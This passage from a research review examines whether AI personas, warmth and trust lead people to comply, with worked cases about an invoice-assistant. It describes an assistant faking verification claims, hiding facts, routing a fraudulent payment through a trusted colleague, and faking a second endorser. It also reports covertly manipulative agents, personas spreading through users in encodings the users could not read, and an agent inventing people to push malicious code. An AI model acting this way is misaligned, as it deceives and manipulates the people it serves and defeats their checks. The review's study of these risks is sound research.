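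In the experiment, people who already trusted the familiar chatbot changed their views slightly more than those who did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The group that received quiet persuasion became a little more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more generally that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared outside them.

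The invoice assistant doesn't have to wait for a chance to persuade the owner, because its job is to ask for approval, so the rarity of political conversations doesn't protect the owner. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment also didn't ask anyone to do anything. The most demanding acts in any of these experiments were signing a petition and giving away a few pounds, and nobody had to keep doing either.

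### Competence as part of the persona

People often have to judge a system's competence from how it presents itself, so treating competence and persona as rivals, as in the sceptical view, is too simple. Participants who talked with the AI persuaders could hardly tell which ones had made false claims. Someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can't check many of them and may conclude that the speaker knows the subject.

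A reputation for neutrality also affects how people receive an argument. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing an AI's intent to persuade makes it less persuasive, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that an AI is also less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. If people responded only to the information in an argument, neither the disclosure nor the perceived bias should matter much. An impartial expert is also a persona, and a developer can train a model to sound like one whether or not it is impartial or expert.

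A real track record is different because the owner can compare the assistant's past advice with what happened. A system without such a record could imitate the signs of one. If a capable system chose its persona by how well it secured compliance, this evidence would give it more reason to pose as meticulous software than as a friend. The invoice assistant could write "Matched to purchase order and delivery note, no discrepancies" without having opened either document.

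## Does a humanlike or warm manner make people comply?

The invoice assistant's remark about how much it has enjoyed the spring accounts gives the owner no reason to approve a payment. To find out whether such remarks still make owners more likely to approve, researchers would have to send many owners a request containing the same facts, worded warmly for some and plainly for the rest, and compare the approval rates.

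The closest experiments measured other acts, such as giving to charity or switching to an AI system's answer. The system's manner made little or no measurable difference to what people did, although most experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect. Manner more clearly affected how people felt about the system. In a month-long trial, people were sadder to finish their conversations with a warm model than with a cold one.

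### Donations, answers and rankings

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people from the UK and the EU chat for three minutes with "Alex", a chatbot raising money for a fictional wildlife charity. The researchers wrote eight personalities for Alex, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each person then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

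The differences in donations between the eight personalities could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). Neither authority nor reasoning style had a detectable effect by itself. People tended to give more to the pessimistic personalities, which dwelt on loss and death and never mentioned hope, but this result was borderline (p = 0.05), and pessimism accounted for only about 1% of the variation in donations.

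Genç and colleagues cautiously suggest that the pessimistic versions put people in a bad mood and that people gave money to relieve it. Those versions did lower people's mood. But contrary to what this explanation would predict, people in a better mood gave more across the whole sample, by about €0.52 for each point on the mood scale.

The experiment had no plain version of Alex, so it compared one character with another. The emotional versions also told personal stories while the rational ones quoted statistics, so the content changed along with the manner. In a separate check with 193 people, only 59% correctly identified whether Alex was authoritative or submissive, the trait that matters most for Weber's theory, and fewer than one in four did so when Alex was both optimistic and submissive. The lack of an effect on donations is therefore weak evidence that authority makes no difference.

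An older experiment made the role more obvious. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021), a physical robot suggested answers to 32 people doing difficult memory and attention tasks. The robot was more persuasive when it acted as a peer than as an authority. This seems to contradict the inference from Weber that claiming a position secures more obedience than being likeable. But the participants may not have accepted that a robot had the right to direct them, whereas "Daniel in accounts" claims a job that the owner already regards as legitimate.

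*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested faces and first names, which are part of what "Daniel" adds. The advisers were still presented as AI. Participants in Japan each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. For each prediction, they gave an answer, read advice from three AI systems and answered again. One group had plain advisers, while the other had advisers that each had a photograph of a human face, a name and a conversational tone.

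The table shows how often people who had disagreed with most of the advisers switched to the advisers' answer. The last two columns split the plain group's results by whether the advisers agreed with each other.

| Prediction | Plain advisers | Humanlike advisers | Plain advisers, split two to one | Plain advisers, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Reoffending | 40% | 41% | 28% | 56% |
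| Dating | 45% | 52% | 35% | 63% |

The faces and names had no significant effect on switching in any of the tasks. But each group had only about 30 people, so the estimates are rough. Judging by the spread of the scores, the true effect in the dating task could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 20. Tsuchiya and Baba also recruited the humanlike group separately instead of assigning people to the two groups at random.

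Agreement among the advisers was associated with a much larger difference, 28 to 40 points. Some of that difference may come from the cases themselves, since unanimous advisers were more often right. Still, an invoice assistant might get more compliance if two other tools also cleared the payment than if it showed a photograph of Daniel.

A few people did seem to respond socially to the humanlike advisers. In the income task, participants who felt more pressure from the advisers also switched more often (a correlation of 0.42), and one complained that an adviser called William was "a bit pushy". But the researchers found no such link in the other two tasks.

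Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested an assistant's manner separately from how it framed its arguments. They asked 240 American investors to rank three anonymised drug companies as investments, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and then rank them again. For half of the participants, the AI matched its style to their personality. For an independently chosen half, it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values. Neither change affected the evidence or the recommendation.

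The tailored arguments raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35% to 59%, and they moved people closer to the AI's ranking. With the matched style, 53% of people changed their ranking, compared with 41% without it, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. The matched style also did not bring people closer to the AI's ranking. They moved towards it by an average of 1.22 with the matched style and 1.25 without it, on a scale where the largest possible move was 4.

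A more noticeable style might have a larger effect. Participants rated the AI's adaptation to their way of communicating only half a point higher, on a seven-point scale, when it matched their style. They noticed tailored arguments much more easily, with a difference of over two points.

The warm message about the invoice uses what the assistant remembers about the owner to signal friendship. It could instead use the same memory to make an argument, for example that this is the supplier she has said she can't do without. The investment experiment suggests that this would influence her decision more. The argument is also easier to defend, if what the assistant tells her is true.

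None of these experiments was large enough to reliably detect the modest effect in the earlier invented example, where a warm persona raised the chance of approval from 30% to 38%. An experiment would need about 550 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Rahman and colleagues had 120 people with the matched style and 120 without it, and the donation experiment had about 180 on each side of each trait. A warm manner could therefore have a small effect that these experiments did not detect, and a system that sends thousands of requests could still gain a good deal from it.

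### Trust is a poor guide to compliance

Researchers often ask people how much they trust or like a system, partly because this is easier than measuring people's behavior. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) compared people's impressions of an AI with how much it changed their opinions. In the study, 1,000 people in the UK spent three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich with GPT-5. The model played an extrovert or an introvert, and argued for or against a proposal on that topic.

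People rated the extroverted model warmer than the introverted one (3.42 vs. 3.03 out of 5) and exchanged slightly more messages with it. But both models changed people's opinions by the same amount, about 0.2 points. Matching the model's personality to the person's didn't help either. Introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did, perhaps because neither side kept the conversation going.

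Agreement had a much stronger effect on people's impressions. Participants rated a model that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. But they changed their opinions more after talking with a model that disagreed with them, so they were poor judges of which model had influenced them. The limits of the opinion scale explain little of this difference, because few participants had opinions so extreme that they could not move further.

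The table sets people's ratings of the AI beside their decisions or opinions in the same experiments.

| Experiment | What changed | Ratings of the AI | Decisions or opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genç and colleagues | Pessimistic instead of optimistic | Less trustworthy and less competent | Donations tended to rise (borderline) |
| Tsuchiya and Baba | Faces, names and conversational tone | More useful, in the dating task only | No clear effect on switching |
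| Eder and colleagues | Extrovert instead of introvert | Warmer | No difference in opinion change |
| Eder and colleagues | Shared the person's opinion | More trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive | Opinions changed less |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments tailored to the person | No detectable change | Rankings moved towards the AI's |

Better ratings did not go with more influence in any of these comparisons. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ruijten with a similar pattern. A dominant system was more persuasive but less liked, and matching the system's style to the user improved impressions without making it more persuasive. They also cite a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI advice, but relied on it just as much.

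In the donation experiment, people who trusted Alex more also gave more, but their trust may not have caused them to give more. Each point of trust went with about €0.97 more in donations, and each point of perceived competence went with another €0.92. The pessimistic versions of Alex lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37. If those ratings caused people to give at these rates, the pessimistic versions should have collected about €0.55 less per person, but they tended to collect more.

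People also rated Alex after deciding what to donate, so some generous donors may have concluded from their own giving that Alex was trustworthy. Others may be more generous and more trusting than average. Either would produce the link between trust and donations even if trust had no effect on giving.

A change in someone's opinion is not a reliable sign that they will comply, either. In the petition experiments described earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much different versions of an AI changed people's attitudes and how much they changed what people did. So a survey in which owners say they trust the warm invoice assistant more wouldn't show whether it gets more payments approved.

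### When the assistant has a hidden goal

People changed their decisions much more in an experiment where some AI agents worked against them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025), 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with one of three agents. A neutral agent tried to help users, a manipulative agent tried to steer them covertly, and a third did the same using a set of explicit psychological tactics.

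When making financial decisions, people shifted towards harmful options 62% of the time with the manipulative agent and 60% with the manipulative agent that had explicit tactics, compared with 36% with the neutral one. For emotional decisions, the rate was about 42% with either manipulative agent and 13% with the neutral one.

These effects of 24 to 30 percentage points are far larger than any effect of manner in the other experiments, but they reflect everything the manipulative agents did, including their manner. Those agents had a different goal from the neutral ones, which could affect the facts they mentioned and the options they praised as well as how friendly they sounded. Warmth may have made people less suspicious of one-sided advice. To measure the effect of warmth separately, the researchers would have needed a cold manipulative agent and a warm neutral one.

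Giving the model explicit tactics for influencing people added nothing, so it apparently didn't need them. An invoice assistant with a hidden goal wouldn't necessarily need a warm manner either. It could write a plain message that leaves out the fact that half the delivery never arrived.

### A month with a warm model

Most of these experiments involved a single conversation, which gives people little time to become attached. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, enrolled 2,028 adults representative of the UK population. Participants talked with a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday.

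Each person talked to one of five versions of the model, ranging from very cold to very warm. The researchers made these versions with a "steering vector", a pattern they added to the model's internal activity to make it warmer or subtracted to make it colder. The warm, "relationship-seeking" versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had their own experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. The cold, "relationship-avoiding" versions were formal and impersonal. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, with a model that could or could not remember earlier conversations.

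The table gives the average difference between the warm and cold versions on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| The model was engaging | 7.4 |
| The model was likeable | 5.4 |
| The model was helpful | 0.2 |
| They felt sad that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| They felt connected and understood | 10.3 |
| They relied on the model | 2.7 |
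| They felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| The model was more like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
| They expected to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and half from people growing to like the cold ones. People never found the warm versions clearly more helpful, and being helpful may matter more for bookkeeping software than being engaging.

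People liked the moderately warm version most and also became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same behaviour, and the typical 2025 model was closer to the moderately warm version than to the warmest one. Making such a model much warmer might therefore reduce people's attachment to it.

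Attachment developed differently from liking. Over the month, people in every group became sadder about the end of each week's conversations, and did so faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model. Over the same period, they felt less connected and understood, and this decline was steeper with the warm versions.

About 23% of participants came to like the model less while becoming sadder to finish talking with it. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would develop it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 who also discussed their emotional lives.

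Gausen (2025), also of the AI Security Institute, presented such results in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, and a summary of the talk calls them "addiction-like". The comparison is only partly right, because a larger dose of an addictive substance usually creates more dependence, while the warmest version here created less attachment than a milder one. The warm versions also had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health.

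Memory of earlier conversations made little difference, even though people clearly noticed it. It moved their view of the model about 3 points towards "friend", compared with more than 14 for a warm manner, and had no effect on how much they liked it. Warm versions seemed to people to remember more, even when they had no memory. So the effect of the warm invoice message may depend more on its tone than on whether the assistant can recall what happened in the spring.

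At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, then let them choose between saying goodbye to the model and leaving immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% chose to do it. They were much sadder about the conversations ending than those who left (66 compared with 36 out of 100).

After a month with the model, people had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as a separate group who had talked with it only once. The researchers had not assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the month-long trial, the moderately warm version received the most farewells, but the coldest also received many, and the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly overall. Some people probably said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version,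 about 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

### Attachment has not been shown to produce compliance

The model had not asked people to say farewell and gained nothing when they did, so the trial's closest measure of compliance was reliance. This score combined two statements: that people wished they could discuss problems with the model between sessions, and that they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. Warm versions raised the score by only 2.7 points, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Discussing emotional topics instead of politics raised it by 8.6 points, and this gap grew over the month. The topic of conversation therefore seems to have affected reliance more than the model's manner did.

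Acting on advice about one's own problems is also different from doing something to further the system's goals. The reliance score has the same weakness as the other ratings because people reported it themselves. Someone who feels close to a model may remember following its advice more often than they did.

These people may not have been attached in the full sense. According to a December 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, true attachment to AI is unproven. The trial's main measure was a single statement about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. Some of that sadness may have been about the end of a pleasant, paid routine. This could help explain why sadness rose in every group in the final week, but not why it was greater with the warm versions, since everyone was losing the same routine.

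Making the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. In tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, although the trial itself used a somewhat narrower range. People may have become attached partly because the warm versions agreed with them.

None of these experiments identified a group of people who reliably made different decisions when the AI had a warm manner. In an exploratory analysis, Rahman and colleagues found that less experienced investors seemed more susceptible to the AI's advice, but this finding was about advice in general, not a friendly style. In the month-long trial, people who discussed their emotional lives relied on the model more than those who discussed politics. A business owner who uses an assistant only to pay suppliers is probably more like the politics group, but the results from emotional conversations become more relevant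 if she also tells it she fears the business is failing.

Kirk and colleagues also tested compliance more directly by having participants discuss with the model each week whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity, but they left the results for a separate paper. Those donations could help show whether attachment or liking matters more, because the two moved in opposite directions during the month. The warm versions' advantage in donations should grow between the first week and the fourth if attachment makes people comply, and shrink if liking does.

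## How trust passes to and through intermediaries

The experiments described so far measured how an AI system's persona affects the person who talks to it. But requests at work often pass through somebody else. An accountant may have recommended the invoice assistant to the owner, or the assistant may convince her office manager, who then asks her to approve the payment. She may comply because she trusts the accountant or the office manager, even if the assistant's manner has no effect on her.

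Trust can involve an intermediary in three ways. A company, profession or person can vouch for the AI system. The system can recommend a product, person or source. A person or another account can pass on the system's requests. Researchers have mostly studied vouching, but requests that others pass on may matter more for compliance, because the person who acts on them may never deal with the AI system.

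### What passes from one party to another

Trust transfer happens when people base their first judgement of an unfamiliar party on their trust in another party that seems connected with it. In *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, a paper about links between websites, Stewart and Zhang (2002) distinguish trusting beliefs from trusting intentions. Trusting beliefs are beliefs that the other party is competent, benevolent, honest and predictable. A trusting intention is a willingness to become vulnerable to that party, for example by buying something from it. Someone can form trusting beliefs because of a connection and still not act on them.

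People form an impression of a group quickly and then interpret new information to fit it, so if two organisations look like one group, people tend to extend their judgement of one to the other. Psychologists use the term "entitativity" for the degree to which a collection of people or organisations seems to form a single group. It is high for a family and very low for a queue at a bank. Stewart and Zhang measure it by how similar two organisations seem and how much they seem to interact.

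Stewart (2003), in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, tested whether links between websites transfer trust. A link made people more likely to think that the two organisations did business together and were similar, which raised their trust in the linked site. In the same experiment, a picture of a building on a shop's website made people more willing to buy from it, because it associated the site with physical shops, which people trusted more. The name "Daniel in accounts" works rather like the picture. It is easy to add, and it associates software with a kind of colleague the owner already trusts.

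Trust passed on by an intermediary may have only a small effect on what people do. In a pretest by Stewart and Zhang, 114 people shopping for a laptop visited the site of a computing magazine they tended to trust and the site of a vendor they had never heard of. People trusted the vendor more when the two seemed to interact more (a coefficient of 0.21), and they intended to buy more when they trusted the vendor more (0.29). If these coefficients are standardised, as is usual in such models, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived interaction would, through trust, raise the intention to buy by only about 0.06 standard deviations (0.21 × 0.29).

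### When a doctor or an institution vouches for the system

The best evidence on vouching for AI comes from medicine. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) had 340 US patients choose between pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch that used AI to detect an irregular heartbeat. The table shows how much each piece of information on the labels raised the chance that patients picked a device as the one they trusted or would accept.

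| Information on the label | Trust (percentage points) | Acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator has approved the device | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High instead of low accuracy | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| The patient's own clinician has verified the results | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Medical experts endorse the device | 7.3 | 9.0 |

Endorsement increased acceptance, but the promise that a clinician had checked the results increased it about twice as much. That promise raised acceptance by 25 points among people who knew little about AI, but by only 10 points among people who knew it well.

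In a second experiment, patients rated one label at a time. They were less inclined to seek a second opinion when the label said that their clinician had verified the results, or that a regulator had approved the device. This is sensible if the clinician or regulator actually did so. But a label can mention a check that nobody made, and patients who believe it may skip their own checks.

A doctor's personal recommendation also has some effect. In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023), Americans imagined choosing between a human specialist and an AI clinic. In some versions, their doctor recommended the AI clinic to all patients and the nurse had confirmed that appointments were available. This multiplied the odds of choosing AI by 1.25, which would turn an even split into 56% choosing AI. The convenient appointments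 may have contributed as much as the recommendation.

In other versions, the doctor told them that studies had proved the AI system more accurate than specialists. This multiplied the odds by 1.48, enough to turn an even split into 60%. The patients had only their doctor's word for the system's competence, so this is not clear evidence that competence matters most. Robertson and colleagues ran the survey in early 2021, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and the choices were hypothetical, as they were in the smartwatch experiment.

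Other research on patients has produced similar findings. The review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* cites three studies in which patients were more likely to trust an AI system that their clinical team endorsed. In *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, an interview study of health app users, one person said that if a therapist recommended an app and it clearly helped, "I don't think I'd question the data that is being collected". A therapist who knows a good deal about the person's health may still not know where the app sends its data.

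An employer or university can also vouch for a system by putting its name on it. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed people at a German university that offered its own chatbot, with the university's logo and colours. By default, it ran on GPT-4o, the same model as ChatGPT at the time. Among 116 people who regularly used both, average trust was 3.60 out of 5 for the university's chatbot and 3.08 for ChatGPT. They also thought the university's chatbot made things up less often.

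Hannig and colleagues found no clear sign of the larger gap that trust transfer would predict among people who trusted the university more. These people tended to trust both chatbots more. Some of the gap may have come from the university's data practices rather than its logo. The university kept conversations out of model training and processed data within the EU, which are good reasons to trust it with private information. Its name didn't seem to make people careless, since they reported checking answers about equally often with both chatbots.

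### Whether a persona can hold trust that its maker lacks

Many people trust chatbots without trusting the companies behind them. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. According to CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 55% trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. Of the people and institutions the survey asked about, only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots for trust.

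The two questions differed, however. According to CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the survey asked whether people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests, and whether they trusted companies to do what is right. Someone could reasonably think that a chatbot gives her good advice while its maker treats artists or workers badly. People may also have thought of their favourite chatbot when answering the first question and the whole industry when answering the second.

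CIP found a 21-point gap between average trust in chatbots and average trust in the companies that develop them, and concludes that trust in chatbots doesn't transfer to the companies. The gap can't establish that, because some trust could transfer and still leave a gap of that size. The people who trust chatbots most may also be the ones who trust the companies most.

If people trust the chatbot more than its maker, the persona may be one reason. A separate name and character could make the assistant and the company look less like a single group, which in Stewart's theory would stop distrust of the company from spreading to the assistant. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that the conversational form creates trust, because users may believe that a chatbot "knows" or "cares" before it has shown competence.

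Usefulness is the other obvious reason. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, neither ChatGPT's reputation nor how humanlike it seemed predicted overall trust after accounting for other qualities, such as expertise. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) found that less established assistants had to earn trust through use. Claude's users, for example, regarded it more highly than its reputation would suggest. People use the chatbot every day but know its maker mainly from the news, so they have many more chances to form a good opinion of the chatbot.

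The campaign to keep GPT-4o is a clearer case of people trusting a persona but not its maker, since the campaigners wanted the model back from a company they accused of betraying them. But they were unusually attached to it. An experiment could give some people an assistant named after its maker and others the same assistant with its own name and character, then show everyone the same bad news about the company. If the persona protects trust, people should lose less trust in the assistant with its own name.

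### When the system does the recommending

The owner's trust in her assistant can also pass to others. If it has handled her invoices well for a year and suggests a new courier, she may give the courier a chance she wouldn't give a stranger. Stewart's experiments resemble this case, with the trusted magazine as the assistant and the unknown laptop vendor as the courier.

A good adviser's recommendation is evidence worth following if the adviser has looked into the matter. But in Stewart's experiments, the magazine's link was enough to raise trust in the vendor, even though a link doesn't show that the magazine has tested anything. Labelling the link as an advertisement may not help. Stewart (2006), in *How hypertext links influence consumer perceptions to build and degrade trust online*, found no difference between links labelled as advertisements and those labelled as leading to a partner.

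Paid recommendations may be even harder to recognise in a conversation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that people can scroll past sponsored search results or install an ad blocker, because these ads are separate from the rest of the page. When an assistant works a promotion into its answer, users may not be able to tell whether the recommendation serves them or a sponsor. A user who trusts an assistant because it has kept accurate books for a year could then extend that trust to a courier company that paid to be recommended.

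An AI system can also lend credibility to a person. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports that patients who saw AI assessments as consistent with their physician's judgement tended to trust the physician more, and often treated the agreement as independent confirmation. This is only an association, and patients who already trusted their physician may have been more likely to see agreement. The confirmation may also not be independent, because a chatbot trained to be agreeable may repeat what a patient tells it about her doctor's opinion and her own.

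When a chatbot and a doctor disagreed, patients rarely sided with the chatbot. Most asked for clarification, used the doctor's explanation to interpret the chatbot's answer, or consulted another physician. So trust in a chatbot doesn't easily displace trust in a doctor, although a small firm's new courier lacks the standing that protects a doctor.

### Watching another agent change its mind

A request may be more persuasive if someone else appears to accept it first. Sasaki and Inaba (2025) tested this with 480 people in Japan in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*. In a text conversation, an AI agent encouraged each person to eat regular or balanced meals. In three-quarters of the conversations, a second AI agent called Yuu joined as another target of the persuasion.

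Yuu was sceptical at first. In two of the groups it switched to agreeing in the third of five turns, and in another it stayed sceptical throughout. Yuu also chatted with some participants beforehand about a habit such as exercise or sleep, expressing empathy and talking about itself. The table compares each group with the participants who had no second agent. The figures are on a five-point scale and are derived from the differences between groups that Sasaki and Inaba report.

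| What Yuu did | Attitude change, compared with no second agent | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatted first, then came round | 0.27 higher | No |
| Came round without chatting first | 0.16 lower | No |
| Chatted first, never came round | 0.36 lower | Yes |

Sasaki and Inaba conclude that people conform to an agent that accepts persuasion, and participants' acceptance jumped in the turn when the second agent, Yuu, was persuaded. But adding a persuaded agent did not clearly work better than having no second agent. Yuu's early doubts seem to have made people less accepting, so part of the jump may have been a recovery. The firmest result is that an unconvinced companion makes people harder to persuade.

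When Yuu was persuaded, people who had had a friendly chat with it first changed their attitude by 0.43 points more than people who had not, a significant difference. This is one of the few results in which something like a relationship with an AI agent was associated with more persuasion, and the relationship was with the fellow listener, not the persuader. But the chat also added five turns about healthy habits, which may have made people more willing to improve their own. A neutral chat of the same length would have helped separate these explanations.

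Participants also knew that Yuu was a "dialogue agent", and Sasaki and Inaba recorded what people said they would like to eat rather than what they ate. Their method would still be easy to copy. A second tool in the invoice system could write, "I had doubts about this one, but the delivery note settles it". The owner might count that as another opinion even if the same model had written both messages.

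### Users who spread a persona's messages

Some people have gone much further than agreeing with an AI system and have worked on its behalf. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes Reddit users who came to believe that a persona had "awakened" in their chatbot, usually GPT-4o, and then promoted it online. Lopez read hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, by hand. Lopez went looking for such accounts, so they can't show how common the behaviour is, and there was no comparison group.

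The pattern usually began around April 2025. Users introduced their persona on forums about AI sentience, often by posting a long manifesto the persona had written, and gradually stopped posting about their earlier interests. Many then took up projects. Some spread "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Others made "spores", files that would let a particular persona continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they produced the intended kind of persona about half the time.

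Eventually, some users stopped writing for themselves and only copied text between the chatbot and the forum. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, another account of the same personas, quotes one such user joking, "We are being used as copy and paste bots". In one exchange that Lopez found, two personas had switched to an encoding that people can't read without converting it, so the users who carried the messages presumably no longer knew what was in them.

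Weber's charismatic leaders rule through unpaid disciples, and these users resemble such disciples more than ordinary customers do. They recruited others and formed communities, but each usually served a separate AI persona rather than a shared leader.

Lopez thinks the behaviour called "parasitic" most likely emerged mostly by accident, through personas that were not themselves malicious. Users often wanted to bring out an unusual persona and were proud to show it off. The name can suggest more of a plan than Lopez claims, though parasites don't usually intend anything. *Persona Parasitology*, a reply to Lopez, notes that talk of parasites has so far been mostly descriptive and asks what the comparison would predict.

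One commenter objected that Lopez had left out what the users believed. If they thought a sentient being was in trouble, the commenter argued, they were posting its messages out of misguided altruism, and calling them infected made as little sense as describing Christianity without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity played a part, but thought the personas had also inflated users' sense of their own importance.

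On either account, people acted because of what the persona claimed about itself. A chatbot's usefulness for ordinary tasks would not explain why people spent weeks posting manifestos for it. Lopez's cases are therefore some of the most suggestive evidence that a persona can get people to do things, at least people who are open to such claims. Lopez thought that heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were the strongest predictors of involvement, though all kinds of people were involved. The cases are weak evidence that a system would choose a persona for this purpose, since a persona that leads people to copy it will spread whether or not anything planned it.

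### One payment request, two routes

A colleague can pass on a request without believing anything so strange. Suppose the invoice assistant has to get a $4,200 invoice paid by Friday, and the bank account on it differs from the one on file. The assistant could write to Ruth, the firm's payments clerk, or to Marcus, the office manager, who has found the assistant friendly and reliable for months. If it chooses Marcus, he forwards the details to Ruth under his own name and adds, "Can you get this one out today?"

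| Check | The assistant asks Ruth | Marcus asks Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote this? | Ruth can see that software did | She sees only Marcus's name |
| Who has approved it? | Software can't approve a new account, so she looks for someone who can | Marcus can, so she stops looking |
| Is the account number right? | She phones the supplier | She assumes that Marcus phoned |
| Why the hurry? | She asks | She doesn't want to hold him up |

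Marcus didn't phone the supplier, because Ruth always does. Each of them relied on a check that they thought the other would make.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the new account belongs to a fraudster, and a call to the supplier would reveal it. Ruth phones 80% of the time when the request comes from software, but only 20% of the time when it comes from Marcus, who phones 10% of the time himself. If the assistant writes to Ruth directly, the fraudulent payment goes through 20% of the time. If it goes through Marcus, the payment succeeds whenever neither of them phones, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. The fraud is more than three times as likely to succeed, even though a second person has handled the request. Marcus would have to phone 75% of the time to make his route as safe as the direct one.

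Ruth never saw the assistant's persona, so an experiment comparing her responses to warm and plain messages might find no effect even if warmth had won over Marcus. A system that works through colleagues needs to charm only one person whom the others trust. It doesn't need a false name either, because Marcus is real and he did send the message. But he may have forwarded it only because the assistant had been right so often, in which case its competence, not its warmth, got the payment approved. A system with no willing colleague could try to invent one by opening a second account to endorse its own request.

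Experiments have tested only a weak version of Marcus's effect, by attributing a language model's text to a human. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants rated their trust in such text at 4.07 out of 5 when it was labelled as human-written and 3.87 when it was labelled as AI-written. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that people trusted accurate AI answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's, but the label made no clear difference to trust in inaccurate ones. In both studies the supposed human source was anonymous rather than a colleague of six years, and participants had no routine check to skip.

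The simplest remedy is for Marcus to say where the request came from and what he has done to check it. "The assistant sent me this, and I haven't checked the account number" would restore most of Ruth's reasons to phone.

### Distrust passes along too

Most research on trust transfer concerns shops, brands and websites, and usually measures first impressions of strangers. Ruth has known Marcus for years and has to keep working with him, so his influence is probably stronger than that of a link on a magazine's site. Like the medical experiments, these studies mostly measured beliefs and intentions, so they don't show how often a clerk actually skips a phone call.

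Vouching for someone can harm whoever vouches. Stewart found in 2006 that a link between two organisations helped the less reputable one but harmed the more reputable one. Bad impressions may also spread more easily than good ones. *A risk of meaning transfer* reports three studies in which celebrities' negative traits passed to the brands they endorsed more readily than their positive traits did.

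Distrust can also spread to people who have no connection with the offender. McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes research by Annabelle Roberts in which consumers' distrust after a bad experience with one provider carried over to the next. For example, a traveller who finds a holiday rental dirty is more likely to distrust the owner of the next one.

If Ruth discovered the fraudulent account, she might stop relying on Marcus, and perhaps on the firm's other software too. Most of the loss would fall on Marcus and the other tools, which would do little to deter a system that needed only the one payment.

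## Have AI systems taken on false identities without being told to?

At least one AI system has. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, an AI agent invented several people and used them to pressure a programmer to accept malicious code. Two older cases are often cited, but in both, humans supplied more of the false identity.

### Two earlier cases

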